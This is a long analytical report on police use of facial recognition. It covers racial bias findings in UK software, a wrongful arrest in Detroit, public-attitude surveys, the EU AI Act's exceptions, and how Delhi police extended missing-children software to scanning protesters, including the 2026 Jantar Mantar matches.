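CaraComp reports that the inspectors found officers who had placed "excessive reliance" on possible matches without enough other checks. It adds that police do not always log their use of the technology, and that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted. When the government published test results showing racial bias in the national database's software, its summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, expressed confidence that "established training, processes and operational practices" protected the public. The finding of excessive reliance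 contradicts that assurance, because those safeguards fail when officers accept a match too readily.

The bias is large. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, reports false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people in searches for people who are not in the database. In 10,000 such searches for each group, the software would wrongly suggest someone about 550 times for Black people, 400 times for Asian people and four times for white people. A careful reviewer would reject most of these candidates, but would have far more to reject for Black and Asian people than for white people.

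Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and asked the inspectorate to look at whether it had affected anyone. The public did not see the results until December 2025. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that, in the meantime, the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to check images against the databases before closing any investigation. That advice may have been reasonable given what inspectors knew, but it made searches more routine while the people most exposed to errors knew nothing about them.

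To find out whether the bias had harmed anyone, researchers would have to identify the people who were falsely matched and then establish what officers did. They cannot begin if the force has no log of the search.

The ICO has reached similar conclusions about records. In August 2026 it published a report on its audits of five forces, which had produced 107 recommendations. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better with data protection law in live use than in retrospective use, and lists clear record-keeping among the areas that need urgent attention. Live cameras attract protests and court challenges, so it isn't surprising that forces document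 their use more carefully than retrospective searches. But detectives use retrospective searches to look for abused children, and such searches led to the known wrongful arrests in Detroit.

These audits test whether forces follow the rules, so a force could meet every requirement without knowing whether its searches solve cases.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Software had matched a poor still from the shop's security camera with an old driving licence photo of Williams. A security contractor, who had watched the recording but not witnessed the theft, then picked him out of a set of photos. Police held Williams for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face, and a detective said the computer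 must have got it wrong. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The software's match and the contractor's choice of Williams both came from one blurry image, so the second did not independently confirm the first. A wrong candidate from the software will usually resemble the culprit, so a person who knows the culprit only from the same image is quite likely to choose the same wrong man.

Until Williams was interviewed, his case would have looked like a success in most police statistics, because the search had returned a candidate, a witness had apparently confirmed it and officers had made an arrest. He found out that software was involved only because of a conversation in the interview room.

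Three such misidentifications in Detroit have led to lawsuits, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. A 2024 settlement made the city's rules stricter, and the number of searches fell sharply. That drop could help show how useful the searches had been. If they had been solving many violent crimes, similar cases should now take longer to solve or remain unsolved more often. But the department told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or a conviction, so neither it nor its critics can show that reducing the searches did no harm.

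### The record an agency would need

The search log suggested earlier could fill most of these gaps by recording six items for each search. Several agencies already record some of these items, as the table shows.

| Entry | What it makes possible | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Every search and every refused request | A success rate | Scotland has no record of refused requests for searches of the Police National Database |
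| Purpose | Separate results for missing children, abuse images and theft | Police Scotland's database searches carry reason codes |
| Result, including the reviewer's decision | An error rate for the software and reviewer together | Police Scotland's bureau receives monthly search volumes but does not track matches |
| Action taken | A count of people whom police approached, stopped or arrested | The Holyhead table counts interventions and arrests |
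| Final outcome | A count of children confirmed safe, convictions and wrong people | Detroit's police have no data on arrests or convictions |
| Leads that police already had | An estimate of what the search added | Absent from the Croydon results |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a force runs 1,000 searches for missing children. Reviewers accept a candidate in 60 of them, and officers confirm that 40 are the right child. In 25 of those 40 cases, a phone record or a relative had already given police the same address. The force could truthfully announce that facial recognition had identified 40 missing children, but 20 of the 60 accepted candidates were wrong, and the software gave police a location they didn't already have in at most 15 cases. Some of those 15 children would have come home anyway, so the software would have added fewer than 15 recoveries. Even so, up to 15 new leads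 from 1,000 quick searches could be well worth having.

The last entry is the most open to wishful thinking, because an officer who has just found a child through a face match may forget that a phone number was also a promising lead. This is another reason for detectives to write down their other leads before each search, and the system should record when they do.

Police may object to more paperwork. If each entry took two minutes, recording all 291,341 British searches would take about 9,700 hours a year, roughly the working time of six people nationwide. Tracking final outcomes would take longer, but forces already record them in their case files, so the main task is to link those files to the search records.

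The log would contain sensitive information, including the names of abused children and of people whom police wrongly suspected, so access to it would need to be restricted. A case number and the six entries would be enough for an auditor, so the log wouldn't need to include photos, and the force could delete those on the usual schedule. The Home Office's planned watchdog could require such a log and publish totals for each purpose without identifying anyone.

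## Public support for different uses

Pollsters have often asked whether the public wants police to use facial recognition, and in Britain most people accept most police uses. Support for using it to find missing people is high, though usually little higher than support for using it to catch suspects. Few police forces, however, can show how many missing people it has helped them find.

### Vulnerable people and suspects in the Home Office survey

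The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) separates live scanning for vulnerable people from live scanning for suspects. In January 2025, researchers surveyed a random sample of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. Overall, 64% supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. The Home Office said the minister who introduced the government's consultation that December was "encouraged by the findings".

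Respondents to the Home Office questionnaire *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology* read a short scenario for each use. In the live suspect scenario, a camera on a police van compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts an officer to a potential match, which the officer reviews before approaching the person. In the other live scenario, the people on the list are "known to be vulnerable and there is concern for their welfare". Two more scenarios covered searching police photos for a suspect and identifying someone in the street with an officer's phone. After each scenario, the researchers asked how acceptable it was for police to use the technology that way.

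| Answer | Live scanning for vulnerable people | Live scanning for suspects | Searching police photos for a suspect | Identifying someone with an officer's phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acceptable | 31% | 24% | 36% | 17% |
| Usually acceptable | 35% | 35% | 45% | 32% |
| Sometimes acceptable | 26% | 29% | 16% | 34% |
| Never acceptable | 5% | 8% | 1% | 11% |
| Don't know | 4% | 4% | 2% | 5% |

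The Home Office's headline figures for public support of live facial recognition, 91% for finding vulnerable people and 88% for finding suspects, include everyone who answered "sometimes". Someone who would allow the cameras only after a kidnapping could give that answer. The scale also has three answers that accept a use and only one that rejects it, with no option such as "rarely acceptable". The share who answered "always" or "usually" is a better guide to support, at 65% for vulnerable people and 59% for suspects.

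A gap of six percentage points is too large to be sampling error in a survey of this size, but it may be partly due to the questionnaire. Everyone answered both questions, apparently with suspects first, and in the second scenario they were told that this time the person had not committed a crime. Respondents who noticed the contrast may have felt that a different answer was expected.

Location made far more difference than purpose. Live scanning in high-crime areas was always or usually acceptable to 79% of respondents, compared with 36% for low-crime areas. When respondents picked acceptable places from a list, 81% chose airports, 61% shopping centres and high streets, 38% schools and 37% residential streets. The airport figure is for police looking for people on a watchlist, not for passport checks. The survey had no question about scanning the public without a particular reason, but the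 36% for low-crime areas is probably the closest measure of support for it.

### Missing people, burglars and border control

The ICO commissioned a survey of 3,216 UK adults in February 2025 on how comfortable they were with police using facial recognition for different purposes. Some 83% were comfortable with its use to find a person reported missing, the same share as for finding a terrorism suspect. The figure was 82% for murder investigations, 78% for theft or burglary and 65% for finding people who police suspected were about to commit a crime. In separate questions, 71% were comfortable with facial recognition at airport border control and 63% with police using it to monitor crowds at protests.

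When the ICO asked only about use "by the police", 63% were comfortable, 15 points fewer than for burglary. Naming almost any definite purpose therefore seems to raise support, so a missing person may be a less powerful example than either advocates or critics assume. Answers to the Home Office's questions about phone checks also suggest this. In those, 67% found a check always or usually acceptable if the officer thought the person was missing, compared with 72% if the officer suspected an offence.

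Public support also depends on where the photos come from. In the ICO's survey, 76% were comfortable with police comparing footage with mugshots. Comfort was lowest for publicly accessible online images, such as those on social media, with 24% uncomfortable. Alan Turing Institute research, reported in Biometric Update's *Brits support police use of biometrics technology but only if its regulated*, found that people who backed police use remained sceptical about private organisations. Trafficking and child abuse investigators often rely on a private company's collection of scraped photos. A survey question that mentions only the victim omits this part of the search, which troubles people most.

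The Home Office has a stake in these results, but POST reports similar overall support in work by the Turing Institute, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and King's College London. King's College London surveyed over 2,000 adults in June 2025 for *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, a joint project with Liberty, a civil liberties group that campaigns against live facial recognition.

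### Older surveys in Britain and the United States

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, had YouGov question 4,109 adults about facial recognition for *Beyond face value* (2019), the first survey of its kind in Britain. According to the ICO, 67% were comfortable with police using the technology to search for suspects or witnesses in CCTV footage. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and "comfortable" meant 5 or above. The midpoint is 5.5, so the 67% includes some people who were slightly more uncomfortable than comfortable.

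The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 US adults in November 2021. Majorities thought widespread police use of facial recognition would probably help find missing persons and solve crimes, but also that police would probably use it to track everyone's location and to watch Black and Hispanic communities more than others. Only 46% called widespread use a good idea for society, while 27% called it a bad idea and 27% were unsure, so at least some of those who expected it to help find missing persons did not call it a good idea. Adults under 30 leaned against it, by 42% to 35%, according to ID Tech Wire.

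Support was higher in an earlier Pew survey that covered a narrower use. Route Fifty's *More than Half of Americans Trust Law Enforcement to Use Facial Recognition* (2019) reports that 59% of respondents found it acceptable for police to use the technology in public spaces to assess security threats. The questions in the two surveys differ too much to show that support fell between them.

### Who worries most

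Concern about facial recognition in policing is much higher among Black and Asian people than the national average. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents conducted with the Turing Institute, 39% of the public were concerned about this use, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. The survey included extra Black and Asian respondents. False accusations worried 54% of the public, 66% of Black people and 62% of Asian people. These worries are well founded, because tests of the national police database's software found higher false positive rates for both groups.

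Trust in the police matters at least as much. In the Home Office survey, support for police use was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. About a fifth of respondents said they would avoid an area with live cameras, or consider avoiding it, and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to say so. If they do stay away, the harm to them will not appear in counts of arrests or false alerts.

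The Home Office also held a public dialogue with under-represented groups, to reach people who might not answer an ordinary consultation. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) lists the dialogue and the survey among the evidence behind ministers' plans for a new law. Such discussions can bring out reasons that a tick-box survey misses, but they cannot show what percentage of the country holds a view.

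The ICO's focus groups give some idea of those reasons. They included Muslim women, people with experience of the criminal justice system and people with little access to digital technology. One Muslim woman had no problem with the technology "if it protects people". A participant in the ex-offenders' group doubted that an officer would ever overrule the software, and expected officers to "just arrest them to be sure". Another said that police already stop groups of Black and Asian teenagers far more than middle-aged white women, and would now photograph the same teenagers.

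### Whether examples and safeguards change minds

None of the surveys described here isolates the effect of a missing-child example, which would require showing it to a random half of respondents and comparing their answers with those of the other half. The surveys do contain some weaker evidence that wording matters.

An older American survey by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes strict limits on the technology, asked several versions of one question. SDM's *Few Americans Want Strict Limits on Facial Recognition Technology* reports that 26% wanted the government to limit facial recognition strictly. Support fell to 18% if limits would come at the expense of public safety, and to 20% if they would stop airports from using the technology to speed up security lines. These drops may not be true experimental effects, because it is unclear whether different people answered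 each version. The public safety version also assumed that limits would make people less safe, which is disputed.

The ICO came closer to testing a missing-person example when it asked about officers using a phone to identify people. At first, 17% of respondents were uncomfortable with the idea, and this rose to 20% after a fuller description. Respondents then saw a list of the grounds on which an officer could use the phone, beginning with people reported missing. 52% said this made them more comfortable, and 7% said less. The missing-person ground can't account for the whole change, because the list also included criminal suspects and threats to life, and officers could act only if the person could not or would not identify themselves, or seemed to have given false details. Everyone saw the same list, so there was no comparison group. Respondents also judged their own change of mind, which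 tends to overstate the effect of any reassuring message.

Support for safeguards also depends on how the question presents their drawbacks. In the same survey, 70% agreed that police should tell people when and where they use live facial recognition. But when told in a later question that people might then cover their faces or stay away, 61% put effectiveness ahead of transparency. Support for the cameras might change just as much if respondents were told about the cameras' drawbacks.

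Information about errors could affect support most. Of those who thought facial recognition was accurate, 83% were comfortable with police use, compared with 30% of those who thought it was not. The gap doesn't measure how much learning the error rate would change opinion, because people who already like the technology may assume that it works. Still, accuracy was the most popular priority for regulation, chosen by 53%.

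The Home Office's sample of 3,920 people was large enough to test whether support for facial recognition depends on whom the cameras are used to find. One half could have read about a missing child and the other about a burglar, with the rest of the wording identical. Each group would have had 1,960 people. An 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference requires about 1,000 per group, or roughly 1,500 after allowing for the survey's weighting. Within each half, some respondents could also have been told how many false alerts the cameras had produced, or how many missing people they had found.

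### Approving of a search that succeeds

People who approve of using facial recognition to find missing people are judging the aim, and they have little information about the results. The Home Office's vulnerable-person scenario in effect presents them with a successful search, in which the software flags a potential match and officers then "approach the vulnerable individual and check their wellbeing". The scenario doesn't mention false matches, deployments that find nobody, or the thousands of other people scanned. The vulnerable person also doesn't object to being found, as some runaways would.

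In the same survey, 71% selected finding vulnerable or missing people as a benefit of the technology. That figure is easy to misuse because it measures belief in the benefit, and few of these respondents can have seen any evidence for it. Only 14% had heard a lot or a fair amount about live scanning for vulnerable people, and 28% had never heard of it. Several members of the ICO's focus groups had formed their ideas from spy films and television crime dramas.

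Two-thirds of the ICO's respondents believed that British police already use facial recognition to locate missing people. Garbett writes that police in London don't use live facial recognition for this. Both may be right, because the ICO's question also covered searches of stored photos. But Londoners who accept the camera vans for the sake of missing children may be mistaken about what the vans are used for.

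Poor information can also make people too hostile to facial recognition. Policing Insight's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, which covers research by the psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, argues that public understanding lags well behind the technology. One participant in the ICO's ex-offenders' group thought the software was "something like 60% less accurate" on Black and ethnic minority people. The real differences in accuracy are serious, but a single figure like that can't describe them.

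### Public support as a reason to permit narrow uses

The surveys are still relevant to the law. How much privacy people should give up for a chance of finding a missing child is a question of values, and in a democracy the public's answer counts even when the size of the chance is uncertain. Governments permit many police methods that nobody has tested in a trial. If most people consistently say in surveys that they would accept a quick scan of their own face to help find a missing child, that is a legitimate reason to allow such scans.

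Outright opposition to the narrow uses is also small. Only 5% of the Home Office's respondents said that live scanning for vulnerable people was never acceptable. Even among the 306 who said never to scanning for suspects, 54% accepted it for murder when they saw a list of offences, and just 30% rejected it for every offence. Liberty's *I oppose facial recognition* calls for a ban on live facial recognition, but its fallback demands would let police use it to search for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation. (They would also require 14 days' public notice of each deployment, which would rule out the cameras in the first two weeks after an abduction.)

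This is public support for the weak conclusion, that the law should permit these particular uses, but not for the strong one. Many people who accept a camera van at an airport don't want one in their own street. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reports an Opinium poll of May 2026 in which more than three in five respondents feared that live facial recognition would wrongly implicate them, and almost 60% saw it as a step towards a surveillance state. People can have such fears and still support the technology. In the ICO's survey, 56% of those who thought police use infringed civil liberties were comfortable with it anyway. But 81% of respondents also wanted police officers to check matches by hand, and 91% wanted every force to follow the same rules, so a government that cites the public's approval should treat those conditions as part of it.

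## Exceptions in law and the later uses of systems bought to find children

Laws that restrict facial recognition often make exceptions for the uses its supporters cite. The European Union's AI Act bans most live scanning by police but lets them use it to search for missing people and trafficking victims. Many critics accept such searches but worry about how police will use the equipment afterwards. In one well-documented example, police in Delhi bought software during a court case about missing children and later used it on political crowds.

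### The exception in the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. The Reporters' Collective's *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India* summarises them.

- Police may search for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people.
- They may try to prevent a specific and imminent terrorist threat.
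- They may look for suspects in certain serious crimes, such as terrorism, murder and rape.

Police can use these powers only after their member state passes its own law, which can be stricter than the Act but not looser. Police then have to follow several steps.

1. They assess how the system will affect people's rights and register it in an EU database.
2. They ask a judge, or an independent authority whose decisions bind them, to authorise the search. The judge must find it necessary and proportionate, with limits on the time, the place and the people sought.
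3. In an emergency they may start at once, but they must ask for authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the results.
4. They notify the national regulators of each use. The regulators report to the European Commission every year, and the Commission publishes the totals.

The search for a missing child is nearly always urgent, so the emergency route could easily become the normal one. The exception also covers missing people of any age, including adults who left by choice and runaways with good reasons for not wanting to be found. A judge would have to exclude those cases by ruling that a search was disproportionate.

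The Act also forbids police from relying on a match alone to make a decision that harms someone legally. Such a rule might not have prevented Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, because officers there also had the security contractor's identification of him.

The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had an exception for victims of crime that specifically mentioned missing children. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to ban live scanning outright, but national governments wanted exceptions, and the final text kept them. Supporters of the exception can argue that looking for one named person who may be in danger is very different from watching a crowd for anyone of interest. Opponents answer that the method is the same, because to look for one girl in a railway station, the cameras must scan everyone who walks through it.

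The same article bans AI systems that build face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the web, with no exception for finding children. European lawmakers therefore made an exception for scanning crowds for missing people, which has little published evidence behind it, but not for building the kind of database that investigators of abuse images credit with identifying victims. One argument for this choice is that an authorised scan has to end, while a scraped database holds millions of people's faces indefinitely.

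### Sweden, Britain, the United States and Amazon

The News Minute's *Explained* reports that Sweden permits live facial recognition only for serious crimes, terrorism investigations and missing-person cases. A prosecutor must authorise it in advance, and the privacy regulator oversees it. Prosecutors usually work more closely with the police than judges do, so the strength of the authorisation requirement depends on how independent the prosecutor is from the investigation.

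Britain plans to permit facial recognition generally and attach conditions. Under the law that ministers promised on 4 November 2026, a police force looking for a missing child would need only a proportionate reason, not a special exception. It could also scan the same street for shoplifters the next day if that was also proportionate. The planned watchdog could seek an injunction, but usually only after a force had scanned some people unlawfully.

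Several US cities ban police use of facial recognition, according to The News Minute, while others allow it under judicial oversight. Washington State's 2020 law has an explicit exception that lets an agency scan faces in real time if a court order authorises it solely to find or identify a missing person or to identify a dead person. The judge has to find that the results are likely to be relevant to that purpose, which is easier to show than necessity.

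Amazon made its own exception in 2020, when it suspended police use of its Rekognition software but continued to supply Thorn and Marinus Analytics. The customers for Thorn's Spotlight and Marinus's Traffic Jam were largely police investigators, so officers could still use Amazon's face comparison through these tools. Amazon relied on the two organisations to limit searches to trafficking cases. The gaps in both organisations' search records would have made this limit hard to audit.

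None of these rules requires police to show that facial recognition finds missing people. Before a search, a judge or prosecutor considers the individual case, including who is missing and how much danger they are in. The EU's annual reports should give the number of authorisation decisions and their results, which would show how many requests judges refused. British records of database searches do not show this. Investigate Europe's *Made in Spain* reports that police forces across the Union have tried such technology, so some should be able to supply further figures. The most useful would be how many missing people the cameras found and how many strangers officers stopped by mistake.

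### From missing children to a political rally

Accounts differ on how far the Delhi High Court approved facial recognition in *Sadhan Haldar*, the missing-children case. Carnegie Endowment (2020) writes that in January 2018 the court directed its use specifically to find missing children. In December 2019 the Internet Freedom Foundation's *The Delhi Police must stop it's facial recognition system* argued that the case contained no clear direction to use the software even for that purpose. The foundation later wrote that the court had authorised this use. The judges did tell police to run a two-week trial. An order to try the software on missing children does not amount to permission to keep it permanently, still less to use it on anyone else.

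Delhi police bought two facial recognition systems on 28 March 2018, a purchase that Pulitzer Center's *Looking Back at the Camera* found in a government list of police equipment. The Indian company Innefu Labs made the systems, and Pelorus Technologies supplied them. Vision Box had offered the police a free system on the condition that they use it only to trace missing children. By buying a different product, the police avoided that condition, whether or not they intended to.

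Police in Delhi bought facial recognition software to find missing children and later used it at a political rally. The Star's *Police use face recognition software as India protests intensify* (2019), citing the Indian Express newspaper, dates the first such use to 22 December 2019, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke in Delhi in defence of a new citizenship law based on religion. Police also ran the software on footage of protests against the law to identify "habitual protesters" and "rowdy elements". Four months before the rally, High Court judges had questioned why the software matched so few missing children.

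A police spokesman told the Indian Express that officers had acted on "credible intelligence inputs about possible disruptions", according to Eastern Eye's *Use of facial recognition in Delhi rally sparks privacy fears*. The spokesman also denied any racial or religious profiling. Many critics of the police might accept checking for dangerous people at a prime minister's rally, but the Indian Express also found that the police had three sets of photos to search. One covered more than 150,000 people with criminal histories, and a second covered 2,000 terror suspects. The third, described as "rabble-rousers and miscreants", came from footage of protests, so a person could get onto a police list by attending a demonstration.

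### "Police investigation"

In January 2020 the Internet Freedom Foundation filed an official information request about the system's legal basis and purpose. The foundation's *Delhi Police* recounts that the police replied on 20 February. They cited *Sadhan Haldar* as the legal basis and wrote that they used the technology to match similar faces for police investigation.

This reply is the best evidence of function creep in Delhi, because the police themselves relied on the children's case to justify using facial recognition in general investigations. The critics did not have to infer that approval for finding children had made other uses easier.

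After riots in Delhi in early 2020, Home Minister Amit Shah told parliament that facial recognition had identified more than 1,900 people for inciting violence. The Wire describes the case of a man it calls Ali, who was arrested that March and in whose case the technology played a central part. He spent more than four and a half years in jail awaiting trial before a court granted him bail.

Police also used the software against people other than the government's opponents. In 2021 they used it to identify people who had shouted anti-Muslim slogans at a rally attended by right-wing organisations. Officers told The Hindu at the time that it could narrow down suspects only marginally and was far from the real-time surveillance that activists feared. That may have been true, but the reassurance depended on the limits of the equipment, so it held only until police had better equipment.

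Since 2022 the police have relied on their own order, dated 9 June of that year. Accounts of this order also conflict. BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* reports that it authorised facial recognition for tracing missing children, identifying unclaimed bodies and investigating serious crime, so by this account it did not cover scanning a protest. Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* reports that the Home Ministry told parliament the system would track "suspected individuals or known criminals" in accordance with the order. By the ministry's account, the order could cover almost any event a suspect might attend. In either case, the police set the limit themselves and could change it without asking a court or parliament.

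The number of cameras also grew, and about 25,000 now feed the police network. Some were installed under a project that the government promoted as improving safety, particularly for women. Estimates of the number of people in the watchlist database range from 20,000 to 350,000.

### 2,873 names at Jantar Mantar

In June 2026, students led by a group called the Cockroach Janta Party began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, over alleged leaks of exam papers for India's medical schools. A march towards parliament on 20 July ended in clashes with police. Mehrotra (2026), in *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site*, reports that the police then had four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits. Police sources said the police were looking only for wanted criminals, absconders and people on file as repeat offenders, and had deployed similar units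 at earlier gatherings.

A. A. Rahim, a member of parliament, asked the Supreme Court to stop the practice. His *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026) describes fixed cameras, a camera van, drones and smart glasses that compared faces with a database. According to the petition, no sign told people that police were scanning them. It cites a 2022 reply in which the police said they generally restricted facial recognition to missing persons, "heinous cases" and the identification of dead bodies.

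The police announced that between 20 and 26 July they had identified 2,873 people with criminal records. In August they told the Supreme Court that the system did not create a profile of every person at the protest site and was not for indiscriminate surveillance, according to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. The police may well have kept no file on people who matched nothing, but the software had to scan peaceful protesters too, because it can only identify people with records by comparing faces with the database.

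The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, went further and told the judges that facial recognition "only captures hardened criminals". The police's own figures make that doubtful. Hindustan Times' *Murder, rape, narcotics* (2026) quotes officials as saying that 989 of the 2,873 people had serious criminal antecedents, which leaves 1,884, almost two-thirds. Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, an article on an Indian exam-coaching site, also gives 1,884 as the number the police listed under other laws rather than under a named serious offence. The police did not tell the court how many of the 2,873 had been convicted and how many were only accused.

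The total is also hard to interpret because the number of people scanned is not public. Rahim puts the crowd at more than 10,000 at its peak. If 10,000 different people came that week, more than a quarter would need a police record for every match to be right. The number scanned may be much higher, since people came and went for days and the cameras also scanned passers-by.

False matches could account for a large share of the police list. Comparing 10,000 faces with 350,000 records takes 3.5 billion comparisons. At a false match rate of about 1 in 1.2 million, the software would report 2,873 matches even if none of the 10,000 people were in the database. Someone therefore needed to check the list, though this calculation does not show that it was wrong.

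### 25 people who were in prison

Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reported on 4 September that at least 25 of the people flagged were already in jail. Sankpal's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition Flaw* links the finding to an investigation by the Indian Express. According to Civilsdaily, the investigation compared police, jail and court records for 205 of those flagged, all accused of murder, attempted murder, rape or sexual offences against children. At least 25 of them, or 12%, had been in Delhi's prisons on the days when the software placed them at the protest.

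It would be wrong to conclude that the other 88% of these matches were correct. Prison records can expose a false match only when the person named was in prison. If the software confuses a protester with a man who is free, he has no such alibi. A rough estimate of all the false matches is therefore:

False matches = false matches to people in prison ÷ share of such people who were in prison

The formula assumes that the software was as likely to confuse a protester with a prisoner as with someone who was not in prison. The shares in the table are invented.

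| Share of people accused of these crimes who were in prison | Estimated false matches among the 205 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50 |
| 25% | 100 |
| 12.5% | 200 |

If half of the people accused of such crimes were in prison, about a quarter of the 205 matches were false, and if only one in eight was in prison, nearly all the matches were false. The police know the real share in prison and could do this calculation in an afternoon. The result would not apply directly to the other 2,668 names, since people accused of lesser offences may have been more or less likely to attend.

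Civilsdaily attributes the 25 cases to a failure in the database and the matching rather than to borderline images. That may be right, for instance if the police had attached photos to the wrong names. But a protester who looked like a prisoner would produce the same result.

The software flagged 22 of the 25 prisoners on 25 or 26 July. A Times of India headline dated 24 July, listed in Rahim's petition, had already put the number of people identified at 2,500. If both the headline and the flag dates are right, most of the known errors came from the last 370 or so names. The police may have lowered a threshold or added a camera on 25 July, or the dates may show when someone entered the match rather than when the camera captured the face. A log of the settings would show which explanation is right.

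### The Supreme Court and the police assurance

The police say that a match alone triggers no action. LiveLaw's *Pleas against police action during CJP student protests* (2026) records Mehta telling the Supreme Court on 18 August that field verification and investigation would follow a match. The rule is sensible, and officers who followed it would quickly clear anyone who had been in prison. But the police have not explained what verification involves or how long it takes, and it was still pending for the people on the list.

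The list had consequences before then. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* reports that the Supreme Court agreed on 13 August to hear Rahim's challenge together with earlier petitions. On 1 September the judges closed the criminal cases across India over the protests and barred new ones. Jain (2026), in *Supreme Court Quashes FIRs Across Country Over Student Protests; Bars Future FIRs*, reports one exception, which allows Delhi police to pursue a single new case against the 2,873.

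A match changed a person's legal position by excluding them from the protection that every other protester received. Someone the software wrongly placed at Jantar Mantar could therefore face an investigation over a protest they never attended.

The exception has limits. Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India* reports that Mehta confined the proposed case to bodily harm and destruction of property. Chief Justice Surya Kant said of the 2,873 people, "We don't say they are offenders", and told the government to file the list of names. Vrinda Grover, a lawyer in the case, objected that the police had only initial evidence that these people were present and no evidence that they had committed an offence. The judges ruled that the order would not be a binding precedent.

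The judges made this decision three days before the prison check appeared. They had the police's total but apparently no error rate, and the reported terms of the order do not settle whether the scanning was lawful. Rahim argues that the scanning was unlawful. In a 2017 case on the right to privacy, the Supreme Court held that the state may intrude on privacy only under a law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to it. Rahim says no law lets police collect the faces of people at a peaceful assembly, since the 2022 act on identifying suspects mainly covers people who have been arrested or convicted. The police answer that they acted proportionately to keep order.

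### Old software or new

It is unclear whether the 2026 deployment against protesters still used any of the missing-children software, because the suppliers have changed. Innefu Labs supplied the 2018 systems. In 2026 the camera van came from Aditya Infotech, under its brand CP Plus, and the smart glasses came from Dimension NXG. The four units at the entrances may have used software from either of those two companies, from Innefu or from another source.

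The thresholds may also differ. BOOM gives a range of 60% to 80% for the glasses in 2026, while police disclosed a threshold of 80% in 2022, but the products may use different scales.

The evidence for function creep in a single system covers 2018 to early 2020, when reports still named Innefu as the source. The events of 2026 show the expansion of a practice rather than function creep in that system. This affects the remedy, because a contract condition such as the one Vision Box offered ends when police buy from another company. A limit therefore has to bind the police force whatever product it uses.

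### How much one city proves

The Delhi case shows that a system approved for finding children can later be used to scan protesters, but not how often this happens. A police force that bought such software and used it only to find children would rarely make the news, just as a search that finds nobody rarely does. Critics who cite Delhi as proof that any exception will lead to the same result are generalizing from one case, as are vendors who cite a rescue as proof that a tool usually works.

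Delhi police might have scanned protests even without the missing children case. According to the Carnegie Endowment, when the Internet Freedom Foundation asked for the legal basis of a planned facial recognition system, the Home Ministry cited a cabinet note from 2009. If the ministry could rely on that note, it did not need missing children to justify the system. The case may have brought the technology to Delhi a few years earlier and given the police a convenient answer in 2020, a smaller effect than critics sometimes imply.

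The disputes over how Canada's federal police and the US immigration agency ICE used Clearview provide partial support. In both, the agency's account made child protection a larger part of its Clearview use than the records seem to show. These cases are weaker evidence than Delhi that uses expanded over time, because the agencies may have used Clearview for other purposes from the start. The ICE records also do not establish that the agency used Clearview to find people to deport.

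The US border agency's 2025 rule is a different kind of expansion, because it covers more travellers for the same purpose of checking their identities. The agency published the proposal first and had to answer objections, so people had a chance to oppose it, which protesters in Delhi did not.

Two cases also suggest that limits can work. Detroit's police searched far less often after the legal settlement, and Canada's federal police went back to Traffic Jam with facial recognition switched off. Both changes followed outside intervention, through a lawsuit in Detroit and a regulator's investigation in Canada. These examples cover only a few years, and neither force had a network of 25,000 cameras.

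### Purpose limits and infrastructure

Supporters of narrow exceptions can accept all the evidence from Delhi and still defend the EU's approach, arguing that Delhi shows what happens without a law and that the answer is to pass one. The Reporters' Collective quotes Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, as saying of the EU's safeguards that "no such protection exists in India". The scanning at Jantar Mantar would have failed the EU's test because police were looking for anyone with a criminal record, not for a missing person or particular suspects in serious crimes. Under the EU's rules, police would have had to justify to a judge whom they were looking for, and regulators would have known about the scanning.

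Critics who see the infrastructure as the danger reply that a law is easier to change than to enforce. Once a city has cameras that can find one missing girl, it can find anyone else by loading a different watchlist. Officers can do that in minutes without the public noticing, and a later government can widen the exception without buying more cameras. Many people who might attend a protest cannot check which list is loaded, so they may stay away even if the police are obeying the law. The EU's rules also would not have helped people scanned in Delhi with European products. Investigate Europe reports that surveillance technology the EU heavily restricts at home is booming in India.

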